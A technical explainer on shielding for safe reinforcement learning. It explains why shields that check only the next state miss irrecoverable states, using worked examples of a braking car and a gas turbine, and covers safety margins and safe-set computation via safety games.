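# Shielding in Reinforcement Learning, and Why Shields That Check Only the Next Step Miss Unavoidable Violations

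## What a shield is and where it sits

Shielding is a technique for keeping a reinforcement-learning agent within a safety rule. A shield is a program that runs alongside the agent, checks each action before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces any that would break the rule. The protection depends on how far ahead the shield checks. If it checks only the next state, it will approve an action that doesn't break the rule immediately but makes a later violation unavoidable.

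### The learning loop

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the current state of its environment (for a delivery drone, its position and speed) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count less than earlier ones.

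The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) gives the example of a drone flying north in a side wind. The drone reaches the cell to the north with probability $p$, and the wind pushes it into the cell to the north-east, which contains a building, with probability $1-p$.

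The agent does not know these probabilities at the start. It learns that an action is harmful by taking it, typically many times. These mistakes do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot or a car on a road needs a safeguard from the first day of training. It also needs one afterwards, because training does not reliably remove the bad behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated car to drive around a block, and without a shield the car was still hitting walls at the end of the run. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) ran standard learning algorithms on two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone, and still found violations after the learning curves had levelled off.

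### Rules that a finite stretch of behaviour can break

Shields mostly enforce what computer scientists call safety properties. Take a trace, meaning an infinite record of states and actions. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite opening stretch, a "bad prefix", after which no continuation can repair the breach. "The tank never holds less than one litre" qualifies, since the first moment below one litre settles the matter. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" does not, because however long the drone has been circling, it might still arrive. (Add a deadline of thirty minutes and the rule becomes a safety property after all: in the thirty-first minute the breach is on record.)

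The distinction matters because a shield can only use what has happened so far. A safety property gives it a definite event to prevent, but Könighofer and colleagues point out that with an open-ended goal any intervention may come too early, since the agent might have met the goal by itself a little later. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce such goals too, but most work on shielding concerns only safety properties.

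The one-litre rule needs only a look at the current state. Other rules concern history. Consider "once the valve closes, it stays closed for three seconds", with one action per second. A valve that has been shut for one second and a valve that has been shut for ten look the same, yet opening the first breaks the rule and opening the second does not. Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a set of lecture slides, call such constraints non-Markovian. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the rule reads

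$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

where $G$ means "at every step" and each $X$ means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

A small automaton, a machine with a handful of internal states, can do the necessary counting:

| Automaton state | Next state if the agent closes the valve or keeps it closed | Next state if the agent opens the valve or keeps it open |
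|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed 1 | Open |
| Closed 1 | Closed 2 | Error |
| Closed 2 | Closed 3 | Error |
| Closed 3 | Closed 3 | Open |

Combining the automaton's state with the environment's state splits "50 litres, valve shut" into "50 litres, Closed 1", "50 litres, Closed 2" and "50 litres, Closed 3". The combined state includes the history the rule needs, so the rule is now never to enter Error. The same construction works for any safety property written in this logic. Violation states are those in which the rule is already broken, and the shield's job is to keep the agent out of them. The construction enlarges the state space to at most the number of environment states times the number of automaton states.

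### Before the agent or after it

A shield can sit at either of two points in the loop. Alshiekh and colleagues call the two kinds of shield preemptive and post-posed, but later work mostly calls them pre-shields and post-shields.

A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses. At each step it

1. reads the current observation and matches it to a state of its own model of the environment,
2. lists the actions that are safe in that state,
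3. hands the list to the agent, which picks one of them, and
4. updates its own state once the action has gone through.

In software, the list of allowed actions is usually a mask, a row of true-or-false values with one entry per action. TempestPy, the Python library that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provides it in this form. The policy then rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions so that they sum to 1. If it gave three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shield blocks the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. To the agent, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with some actions missing, so learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, provided that the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. The drawback is that the learning algorithm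 has to accept a mask, though several popular ones have versions that do.

A post-shield checks each action the agent proposes before it reaches the environment. It passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, a random safe action, or the safe action to which the agent assigns the highest value. When actions are continuous quantities such as steering angles, the shield can pick the safe action closest to the proposed one, which Krasowski and colleagues call projection. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. A post-shield fits almost any agent, including one that is already trained, because it needs only the agent's proposed action.

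There is limited evidence on which arrangement trains better. Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms on the drone task, with ten random seeds each, and found that replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave higher rewards on average than projection or masking. I would not conclude from this that pre-shields train worse, because for continuous actions their masking method could only represent the allowed actions as a box centred in the full range, which can exclude many safe actions.

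### What the agent learns from a rejected action

Post-shielding makes it unclear what reward the agent should record for an action that the shield replaces. Suppose the agent proposes action $a$, the shield executes $a'$ instead, and the environment returns reward $r$. Then $r$ is the reward for $a'$, and there is no observed reward for $a$ because it was never executed.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to assign a reward to $a$. The first gives $a$ an artificial negative reward, so the agent learns to avoid it without the violation ever taking place. The second gives $a$ the reward $r$, as though $a$ had produced it. The agent then learns to value $a$ and $a'$ equally in that state, and nothing discourages it from proposing $a$. Its final policy may well include unsafe proposals that work only because the shield corrects them, and the agent will carry them out if the shield is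 switched off after training.

Under all of these arrangements, the shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent was penalized for proposing unsafe actions. No theorem guarantees that the final policy is free of unsafe actions, and in a state the agent rarely visited, it may never have proposed the unsafe action and so never have been penalized for it. With pre-shielding, the agent learns nothing about the masked actions because it can never try them.

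It is less clear which record leads to better learning. Könighofer and colleagues advise tying the reward to the action that the shield chose, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the value of actions, learn from the executed action. That advice suits algorithms that can learn from actions their own policy did not choose. It suits "on-policy" algorithms less well, because they assume that every action they learn from came from their current policy, and a shield's substitute did not. In the drone experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Recording the executed action made results worse when the shield replaced actions at random, though it helped when the shield used projection. In one of the grid worlds of Alshiekh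 and colleagues, however, agents with penalties settled on a suboptimal path, and the only agent to find the best path submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty. These tasks are small and their results conflict, so it is probably best to test the choice case by case.

### Penalties and cost limits

The more familiar way to discourage bad behaviour is to subtract points for it. But an agent that maximises expected reward will still misbehave when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. For example, if a crash loses the agent 100 points and a shortcut carries a 1% risk of crashing, the expected penalty is one point, so the agent will take the shortcut if it saves two points' worth of time. Raising the penalty helps in this case but can impair learning in others. In a nine-by-nine grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues gave an unshielded agent large penalties for unsafe actions,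 and it never reached the reward that the shielded agent did. Krasowski and colleagues also note that the designer may leave something out of the penalty, and that the trained agent may act unsafely in unfamiliar states.

A second approach keeps safety separate from reward. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 per violation, and the algorithm maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit $d$. The designer no longer has to weigh points for speed against points for crashes. But the limit applies to an average, so with $d = 0.01$ per episode, a policy that commits one violation in every hundred episodes satisfies it. The agent also has to learn about costs by incurring them, so early training can be as dangerous as before.

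Unlike both methods, a shield needs a model of the environment, or at least of the part that matters for safety. This is usually an abstraction, a simplified model that allows every behaviour the real environment can show, and the shield's guarantee is only as good as that model. For example, a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot correct a camera that fails to detect another aircraft. Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields in reinforcement-learning research to the effort of modelling and a lack of convenient tools. Some recent work, such as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns the safety-relevant dynamics from data instead of assuming them.

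A shield can speed up training as well as make it safer. Könighofer and colleagues had a drone deliver packages while a second drone, modelled as an opponent, tried to collide with it. The shielded agent never crashed and learned the task in a fraction of the time needed without a shield, presumably because the shield handled the difficult work of avoiding collisions. But a restrictive shield can also slow learning by keeping the agent from exploring states that it could have learned from. Designers can also combine a shield with penalties.

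### Three demands on a shield

The first requirement for a shield is correctness, which means that the agent never breaks the rule while the shield is in place. Correctness alone is too easy to achieve. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a traffic-light controller at a crossing, where the two roads must never both have a green light. A shield that keeps both lights red forever is correct, but it lets no cars through.

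The second requirement is therefore least interference, which means the shield should step in only when it must. Alshiekh and colleagues make this precise for their shields: if the shield forbids an action, then in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, that action carries a nonzero probability of a later violation whatever the agent does next. Least interference is thus relative to the model. A crude abstraction admits more environments, some of them dangerous, so the shield forbids more actions.

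The third demand is that the list of allowed actions never be empty. It sounds like a technicality, but it is the demand that forces a shield to look beyond the next step. Suppose an action leads to a state that breaks no rule but in which every further action does. If the shield approves the action, then one step later it has nothing left to offer. So it has to reject the action now, and by the same reasoning it has to reject any action that leads to a state where all the actions have just become unacceptable, and so on backwards. Krasowski and colleagues state the resulting condition compactly for tasks without a fixed end: an action counts as safe only if every state it can lead to

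- is not a violation state, and
- itself has at least one safe action.

If the agent starts in a state that has a safe action, a short induction shows that it can avoid violations forever. This condition alone does not determine which actions the shield lists, because an overcautious shield can also satisfy it. The second requirement determines them by making the lists as long as the condition permits.

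Sometimes no such list exists, such as when the agent starts in a state where it cannot avoid a violation, or when the model allows for rare events that no action can rule out. The shield then needs a fallback and can no longer give an absolute guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer's fallback permits the actions with the lowest risk of violation, while Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirement where possible.

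### Where the idea came from

Anand and colleagues cite supervisory control and runtime enforcement as the foundations of shielding. In supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, a high-level controller switches off certain actions of the system below it. In runtime enforcement, which comes from computer science, a monitor watches a running program and steps in when the program is about to break a rule. Schneider's version halts the program. Later versions insert or suppress actions, or hold them in a buffer until they are known to be harmless.

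In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields for hardware circuits such as traffic-light controllers, which cannot halt or delay their output for a few steps. The shield had to correct a wrong output in the same time step, without knowing future inputs. They called the automatic construction of such a component "shield synthesis". Because the shield had to enforce only a few critical properties, the method could be used even when the circuit itself was too complex to verify. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, replacing the untrusted circuit with a learning agent. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover.

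These early shields already planned ahead. In one example from Bloem and colleagues, a circuit's output bit should match its input bit. A mismatch doesn't break a rule immediately, but it puts the system in a state where whether a violation follows depends only on the next input, which the shield cannot change. Their shield therefore corrects the mismatch, one step before any violation could occur. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, and they call planning ahead "the true power of synthesis".

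The greedy shield simplifies this design by rejecting an action only if the next state is a violation state. This takes one short check per action and no analysis of what comes later. On the road to the cliff, it allows full speed until the last step before the edge.

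## Why checking only the next state fails

Write $B$ for the set of violation states and $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In state $s$, a greedy shield allows exactly the actions

$$\{a : T(s,a) \notin B\}$$

and blocks the rest. If an action can have several outcomes, the shield allows it only when none of the possible next states lies in $B$. Some authors call such a check myopic.

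*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) defines a full shield as one that also keeps the agent out of any state from which a violation is unavoidable.

### Greedy checks in use

Greedy checks are common because they require little, and the simplest are hand-written rules. In *Don't do it*, Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) wrote rules for a toy road-crossing game and four Atari games, including Freeway, where the agent has to cross a road full of cars. One rule forbids the action "up" if a car is close to the agent and directly above it. When the agent picks a forbidden action, the program substitutes a random action that breaks no rule, or any random action if they all break one. Nikonova and colleagues chose not to define safety through next states, since that would require a model of the game, but their collision rules have much the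 same effect because they forbid actions that would cause an immediate crash. They report that the agent trained more safely and learned faster with the rules than without them.

Control engineers have a version of the next-step check for systems they know little about, such as a spacecraft landing on an asteroid with an irregular shape and weak gravity. The controller in *Robust Myopic Control for Systems with Imperfect Observations* (Ge, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) applies a few test inputs, estimates from the results how the craft is responding, and scores each possible action by the state it predicts will follow a short time later. If that state is hazardous, the action scores $-\infty$ and the controller won't choose it, "provided there are any better choices". In a demonstration, an agent with momentum steers around a semicircular obstacle and reaches its target. But the score there also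 includes a term that falls as the agent gets closer to the obstacle, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the next-step check would work by itself.

Continuous actions need a different method, because there are infinitely many of them to check. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a "safety layer" after the agent's policy. The layer watches a safety signal $\bar c$, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. A small neural network $g$, trained beforehand on episodes of random actions, predicts how the signal will respond to an action over one step:

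$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The layer then finds the action closest to the agent's proposal $a_0$ for which the prediction stays within the limit. If only one limit is in play at a time, the answer has a closed form:

$$a^* = a_0 - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a_0 - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right)$$

Suppose the temperature is 68 degrees, the limit is 70, and each unit of action adds one degree. If the agent proposes 4 units, the predicted temperature is 72, so the layer cuts the action to 2 units, which brings the temperature to the limit. This is harmless if the agent can hold it there, but if the temperature is still climbing under its own momentum, the next step may have no acceptable action. Dalal and colleagues' formula assumes that an acceptable action exists. They acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects, but argue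 that correcting over one or a few steps is usually enough in the physical systems they have in mind.

### A car and a wall

In a small example, a car is $d$ cells from a wall and moves at speed $v$. At each step the agent brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes $v$ by $-1$, $0$ or $+1$ (a stationary car cannot reverse). Then the car moves $v$ cells toward the wall. It has crashed if $d$ falls below 0, but at $d = 0$ it is touching the wall unharmed.

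Start at $d=5$, $v=3$, or $(5,3)$ for short. The greedy shield checks whether each action leads to a negative $d$ and finds that none does:

| First action | Next state | Greedy shield | What happens if the car brakes at every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | $(3,2)$ | Allows | $(2,1)$, then $(2,0)$: the car stops two cells from the wall |
| Coast | $(2,3)$ | Allows | $(0,2)$, then $(-1,1)$: crash |
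| Accelerate | $(1,4)$ | Allows | $(-2,3)$: crash |

After the car coasts or accelerates, we only need to check what happens if it brakes at every later step. Constant braking gives it the lowest speed and the most remaining distance at every later moment, so if it still crashes, no other sequence of actions can prevent the crash. Braking is the only safe action at $(5,3)$, but the greedy shield allows all three.

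The shield intervenes too late. If the agent has coasted to $(2,3)$, the shield blocks coasting and accelerating and leaves only the brake. Braking brings the car to $(0,2)$, where every action ends in the wall, so the shield blocks them all. If the agent accelerated at the start, the shield runs out of actions one step sooner, at $(1,4)$.

The braking distance explains all of this. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at every step travels

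$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells before it stops. That is 1 cell at speed 2, 3 cells at speed 3 and 6 cells at speed 4. The car at $(2,3)$ needs 3 cells and has 2. The greedy shield never makes this comparison, because it tests only whether $d$ is negative.

### Irrecoverable states

The state $(2,3)$ breaks no rule, but a crash is certain. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every infinite sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. A state that is not a violation is recoverable if at least one sequence of actions from it avoids violations forever. They illustrate this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. One has not hit the pedestrian but can no longer stop in time, while the other can still stop if it slows down now.

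*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines the robotics version of this idea as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Whether a state meets this definition depends on how the robot and the obstacles move, not only on the distance to the nearest object. Earlier work on motion planning had already described the idea using the terms "obstacle shadows" and "regions of inevitable collision".

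In reinforcement learning, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, used a more graded vocabulary. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold, and a state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. A state is critical if it is not supercritical but offers at least one action that is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. The names line up roughly as follows for environments without chance:

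| Term used here | Hans and colleagues | Thomas and colleagues | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation state | Result of a fatal transition | Safety violation | Collision |
| Irrecoverable state | Supercritical | Irrecoverable | Inevitable collision state |
| Recoverable state | Critical or safe | Safe | No common name |

When the environment includes chance or an opponent, "supercritical" also covers dangerous states, where the agent can't rule out a violation but one isn't certain. "Critical" usefully describes the car at $(5,3)$, which can still stop but can also take an action that makes stopping in time impossible. Greedy shields fail in critical states. They decide correctly in states that Hans and colleagues would call safe, because no single action there leads to a violation or an irrecoverable state.

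Nor do irrecoverable states always look worrying. Hans and colleagues built a simplified gas turbine in which more fuel $f$ means more power but also a humming $h$ in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. The agent can raise or lower the fuel by 0.05 per step or keep it constant, and then the humming changes to

$$h_{t+1} = \max\left(2f_{t+1}h_t,\ \frac{f_{t+1}}{5}\right)$$

Above $f = 0.5$, existing humming grows at every step. The reward, calculated from the new state, is $4f^2 - \left(\frac{h - f/5}{5}\right)^2$, and a reward below $-1$ counts as fatal.

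Suppose a turbine is at $f = 0.9$ and $h = 2$. The reward for arriving there is about 3.1, which is far above the fatal threshold and nearly three times the 1.166 that the optimal policy averages. If the agent then cuts fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 3.4, 5.4, 8.2 and 11.4 over the next four steps, and the rewards are about 2.5, 1.4, $-0.3$ and $-3.1$. The fourth transition is fatal. Any other choice of fuel leaves the humming at least as high after four steps, and a humming level of 11.4 is fatal at every fuel setting the turbine allows. The state is therefore irrecoverable, but an agent that hasn't yet learned about the long-term consequences would find its high reward attractive, and a greedy shield would not intervene until the last step.

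### Why a cleverer greedy shield would not help

No program working from the same next-step information as the car's shield can tell $(2,3)$ from a harmless state, so redesigning the shield without giving it more information would not help. The following argument shows why.

1. A greedy shield's answer at a state $s$ depends only on the next-step labels, that is, on which actions lead directly to a violation state.
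2. Two environments can have the same labels at $s$ although some action $a$ leads to a recoverable state in one and to an irrecoverable state in the other.
3. The shield therefore gives the same answer about $a$ in both.
4. It ought to allow $a$ where the next state is recoverable, because a shield should interfere only when it must. It ought to block $a$ where the next state is irrecoverable, because a shield should prevent every violation it can.
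5. Whichever answer it gives is wrong in one of the two environments.

Premise 1 is the definition of a greedy shield. A small change to the road gives an example for Premise 2. Suppose the car reaches gravel after the first step, and braking on gravel takes off up to three units of speed per step. A car that has coasted from $(5,3)$ to $(2,3)$ can then stop dead, and one that has accelerated to $(1,4)$ can brake to speed 1, touch the wall and stop. The shield should therefore allow all three actions at $(5,3)$ if there is gravel ahead, but only braking on the ordinary road, even though the labels at $(5,3)$ and the next states are the same in both cases.

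Randomising the answer doesn't help. A shield that allows coasting with probability $p$ makes a mistake with probability $p$ on the ordinary road and $1-p$ on gravel, and one of these is at least one half. Memory may help if the car has driven on the same surface before. But if the two roads differ only in places the car has never visited, its history is the same on both, and the shield still makes a mistake with probability at least one half on one of them.

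Blocking whenever safety is uncertain doesn't work either, because for any action, there is some environment with the same labels in which that action later leads to a violation. To prevent violations in all of these environments, a shield would have to block every action, so it would fail as badly as the traffic-light controller that keeps both lights red.

A one-step check can be correct if it uses information about later steps that the labels do not contain. For example, a program that knows the car's braking distance can check only the next state and get the right answer. Without such information, checking any fixed number of steps ahead can also fail, because two environments can agree for that many steps and differ afterwards. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a robot with a lookahead of two cells. It can avoid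 a nearby vat of acid, but it cannot tell that a conveyor belt beside it leads unavoidably into another vat.

### When a greedy check is enough

Some environments have no irrecoverable states within reach, and there a greedy shield is all anyone needs. The exact condition is that every non-violating state the agent can reach has at least one non-violating successor. (With several possible outcomes, it must have at least one action whose possible outcomes are all non-violating.)

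This is sufficient by the same induction as for shields in general. From a non-violating state, the greedy shield can always allow at least one action, and every action it allows leads to another non-violating state. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks only actions that immediately cause a violation.

The condition is also necessary. If it fails, the agent can reach a non-violating state in which every action is a violation, and the greedy shield may approve every step on the way there. In the car example this happens at $(0,2)$ and $(1,4)$. The condition has to hold at every state the agent can reach, not just the current one. For example, $(2,3)$ has a non-violating successor, $(0,2)$, but every action at $(0,2)$ is a violation. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a shield non-blocking if its list of allowed actions never becomes empty,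 and a greedy shield is reliable exactly when it is non-blocking.

The condition is met most simply when hazards don't move and the agent can stop immediately. For example, a robot that moves one cell at a time around fixed pits can always stay where it is. The condition fails when the agent has momentum, when hazards move, or when the agent can enter a dead end such as a one-way corridor.

### Evidence from three games

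Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid with stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent must keep its car off the grass. One method they tested was a rejection shield, which makes the agent redraw its action until one satisfies the safety rules. The table gives the violations accumulated over 600,000 training steps with perfect sensors, averaged over five runs. Each game has its own scale, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

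| Game | No shield | Rejection shield |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, actions have certain effects | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Stars, actions have random effects | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 |

In the first row, checking only the next state should be enough, because the fires don't move and the agent can stay where it is. The shield prevented essentially all violations. It did worse when actions had random effects, presumably because its rules check the cell the agent intends to enter, and the agent may end up in a different one. In Pacman, the ghosts can close in on the agent even if it has made no mistake, and most of the violations remained even though the shield looked two steps ahead.

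In Car Racing, the shield made things worse. Its sensors detect grass in front of the car and to either side. If there is grass on the left but not the right, for example, the rules forbid accelerating and turning left. Yang and colleagues blame the car's inertia, which the sensors do not measure. They think an agent with such incomplete sensors has to act a little unsafely to learn, and the rejection shield prevents that. This case is worse than the car and the wall, where the greedy shield at least predicts the next state correctly.

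Their own method replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability. A small program of logical rules calculates how likely each action is to be safe, given uncertain sensor readings. Suppose the sensors give an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and the rules say that accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Then accelerating is safe with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. The shielded policy $\pi^+$ scales the original policy $\pi$ by these probabilities:

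$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

where the denominator is the chance that an action drawn from $\pi$ is safe. Actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely. If all the probabilities are 0 or 1, this is the same as masking. The method also adds a term to the training objective that penalises unsafe policies.

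Using probabilities does not fix the problem of looking only one step ahead. In Car Racing, the shielded policy without the penalty term still scored 0.58 and 0.32 for violations on the two tracks, compared with 0.14 and 0.20 for the policy with only the penalty term. Where the rules left out the car's momentum, the training penalty improved safety more than the shield did.

Yang and colleagues then varied how many steps ahead the Pacman rules look:

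| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Return | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not given | not given |

The system compiles the rules into a circuit so that it can calculate probabilities quickly. In this game, checking three steps ahead instead of one cut violations by about 30% and slightly raised the return. The two-step figures match those for the one-ghost game in the main experiments, where an agent without a shield scored 0.92. If the runs are comparable, the one-step shield removed only about a tenth of the violations. However, computation time rises steeply with the number of steps, and four steps took almost half a minute per evaluation.

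These figures support the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, because each extra step also added sensors. With four sensors, the shield covers only the adjacent cells, so it can miss a ghost two cells away that moves into the same cell as the agent on the next step. Some of the gain from the second step may come from catching these collisions. The two-step rules also assume that the agent stands still after its first move, so they don't search for a second move that would save it. A shield that only makes bad actions less likely will still let some through, however far ahead it looks.

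### Adding a safety margin

The obvious fix is to keep the greedy check but count more states as violations. If the shield treats every state fewer than three cells from the wall as a violation, it makes the right decision at $(5,3)$. It blocks coasting, which would leave 2 cells, and accelerating, which would leave 1, but allows braking, which would leave 3.

The same margin fails elsewhere:

| State | Action | Next state | Three-cell margin | Can the car still stop? |
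|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(5,3)$ | Coast | $(2,3)$ | Blocks | No, it needs 3 cells and has 2 |
| $(7,4)$ | Coast | $(3,4)$ | Allows | No, it needs 6 cells and has 3 |
| $(3,1)$ | Coast | $(2,1)$ | Blocks | Yes, at once |

At speed 4 the margin is too small and the car crashes. At speed 1 it is larger than necessary, so the shield prevents the car from creeping up to the wall even though it could do so safely. The shield can also block every action even when the car can still avoid a crash. At $(3,2)$, for example, even braking takes the car inside the margin. The shield therefore needs a fallback policy, in this case braking until the car stops.

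A margin can guarantee safety if it covers the worst case. For a car with top speed $V$, a margin of $V(V-1)/2$ cells with full braking as the fallback will always prevent a crash. The margin is 10 cells for a top speed of 5 and 45 cells for a top speed of 10, and the car must stay out of those cells even when it is barely moving. Choosing the margin also requires knowing how the car brakes, which is part of the analysis that a greedy shield was supposed to avoid.

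Even so, margins have worked in practice. Dalal and colleagues used one in all four of their simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent moves a ball inside an interval or a cube with sides of length 1, and the safety layer starts correcting actions once the ball is within 0.1 of the edge. In the other two, the agent steers a spaceship between walls, with a margin of 0.05 in a corridor of width 1. Across ten runs of each task, the agent with the safety layer never violated a limit. Without the layer, the same learning algorithm had many violations, even when it was penalized for going near the walls.

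The ball tasks are the easier test, since the agent sets the ball's velocity directly and can reverse it with its next action. The spaceship has momentum, so its lack of violations is stronger evidence that the margin works. A margin of 0.05 was enough for the speeds that this ship reached in these episodes, but no calculation shows that it is enough in general, and a ship with a more powerful engine might need a larger one. The drawback of a margin was also hard to see in these tasks. A margin of 0.1 on every side of a unit cube removes $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%, of its volume, but the ball's targets always lay at least 0.2 from the edge, so the agent had no reason to enter the excluded region.

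Margins work better for bounded measurement errors than for braking distances. Ge and colleagues gave their controller wrong readings of the agent's position, with five different constant errors, and it hit the obstacle every time. When they made the controller allow for errors up to one and a half times the true size, it avoided the obstacle every time. This error bound is a single number that holds at any speed, whereas the right braking distance changes with speed and, in most environments, with other things, such as where the ghosts are.

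A shield that analyses long-term risk sets its own safety margins, so nobody has to guess them beforehand. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's grid worlds, the agent walks on slippery ground beside lava. The calculated risk and the user's threshold, either 1% or 0.1%, determine the minimum distance the shield keeps between the agent and the lava.

### Relabelling the irrecoverable states

The other reply is to keep the one-step check but count irrecoverable states as violations. Let $I$ be the set of irrecoverable states. The shield then allows an action only if the next state lies outside both $B$ and $I$. At $(5,3)$, $(2,3)$ and $(1,4)$ now count as violations, so the shield allows only braking.

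This works in every environment without chance or opponents. A recoverable state has, by definition, some sequence of actions that avoids violations forever. After the first action, the rest of the sequence still avoids violations, so the next state is recoverable too. Every recoverable state therefore has a recoverable successor, and the condition for greedy checking holds with the new labels. The shield also blocks only actions that would make a violation unavoidable.

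The one-step form of the check is therefore not the problem. Pranger and Könighofer's shield also gives the agent a mask, but it computes the mask's values by analyzing what can happen after each action.

But someone has to find $I$ first. Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer can list the violations, such as a robot falling over, but not the irrecoverable states, because listing those would require knowing how the system moves. Hans and colleagues likewise doubt that anyone could specify in advance how safe each action is in a real plant, and they estimate it from data.

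Adding the obvious cases by hand isn't enough either. Suppose the designer marks every state in which all actions lead directly to a crash. This catches $(1,4)$ and $(0,2)$ but misses $(2,3)$, because braking there leads to $(0,2)$, which was not yet marked. A second pass with the new labels catches $(2,3)$, but catching $(5,4)$ takes a third, because braking there leads to $(2,3)$. At higher speeds these chains are longer, and each pass needs a model of where every action leads.

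## Computing the safe set exactly

Given a model of where every action can lead, a program can mark the dead ends automatically, making passes over the states until one marks nothing new. The states that remain unmarked form the safe set, the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever. Control theorists call it the viability kernel or the maximal controlled invariant set.

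### The safety game

Each of the car's actions has a single outcome, but most environments can respond to an action in several ways. Researchers in formal methods handle this with a safety game, which treats the environment as an opponent. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the outcomes that the model lists for that action. The agent wins if the play never reaches a violation state; otherwise, the environment wins. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case at once, because a strategy that stays safe in the worst possible wind also stays safe in any other wind.

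*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* turns the drone's Markov decision process into such a game by deleting the probabilities. When the drone flies north, the wind player decides whether it arrives in the cell to the north or the one to the north-east. Alshiekh and colleagues let the environment move first by revealing an observation, and the agent then responds, but the idea is the same. Game theorists call the safe set the winning region because it contains exactly the states from which the agent has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does.

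### Working backwards from the violations

Write $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ for the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm collects the states from which the environment can win. It starts with the violation states, $D_0 = B$, and each pass adds every state in which the agent has no good action left:

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{s : \mathrm{Post}(s,a) \cap D_k \neq \emptyset \text{ for every action } a\}$$

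An action is unsafe if any of its possible outcomes lies in the set, since the environment may produce that outcome. The algorithm stops when a pass adds no states. If the model has finitely many states, it must eventually stop, because every earlier pass adds at least one. The final set is $D$, and the safe set $W$ contains every state outside it.

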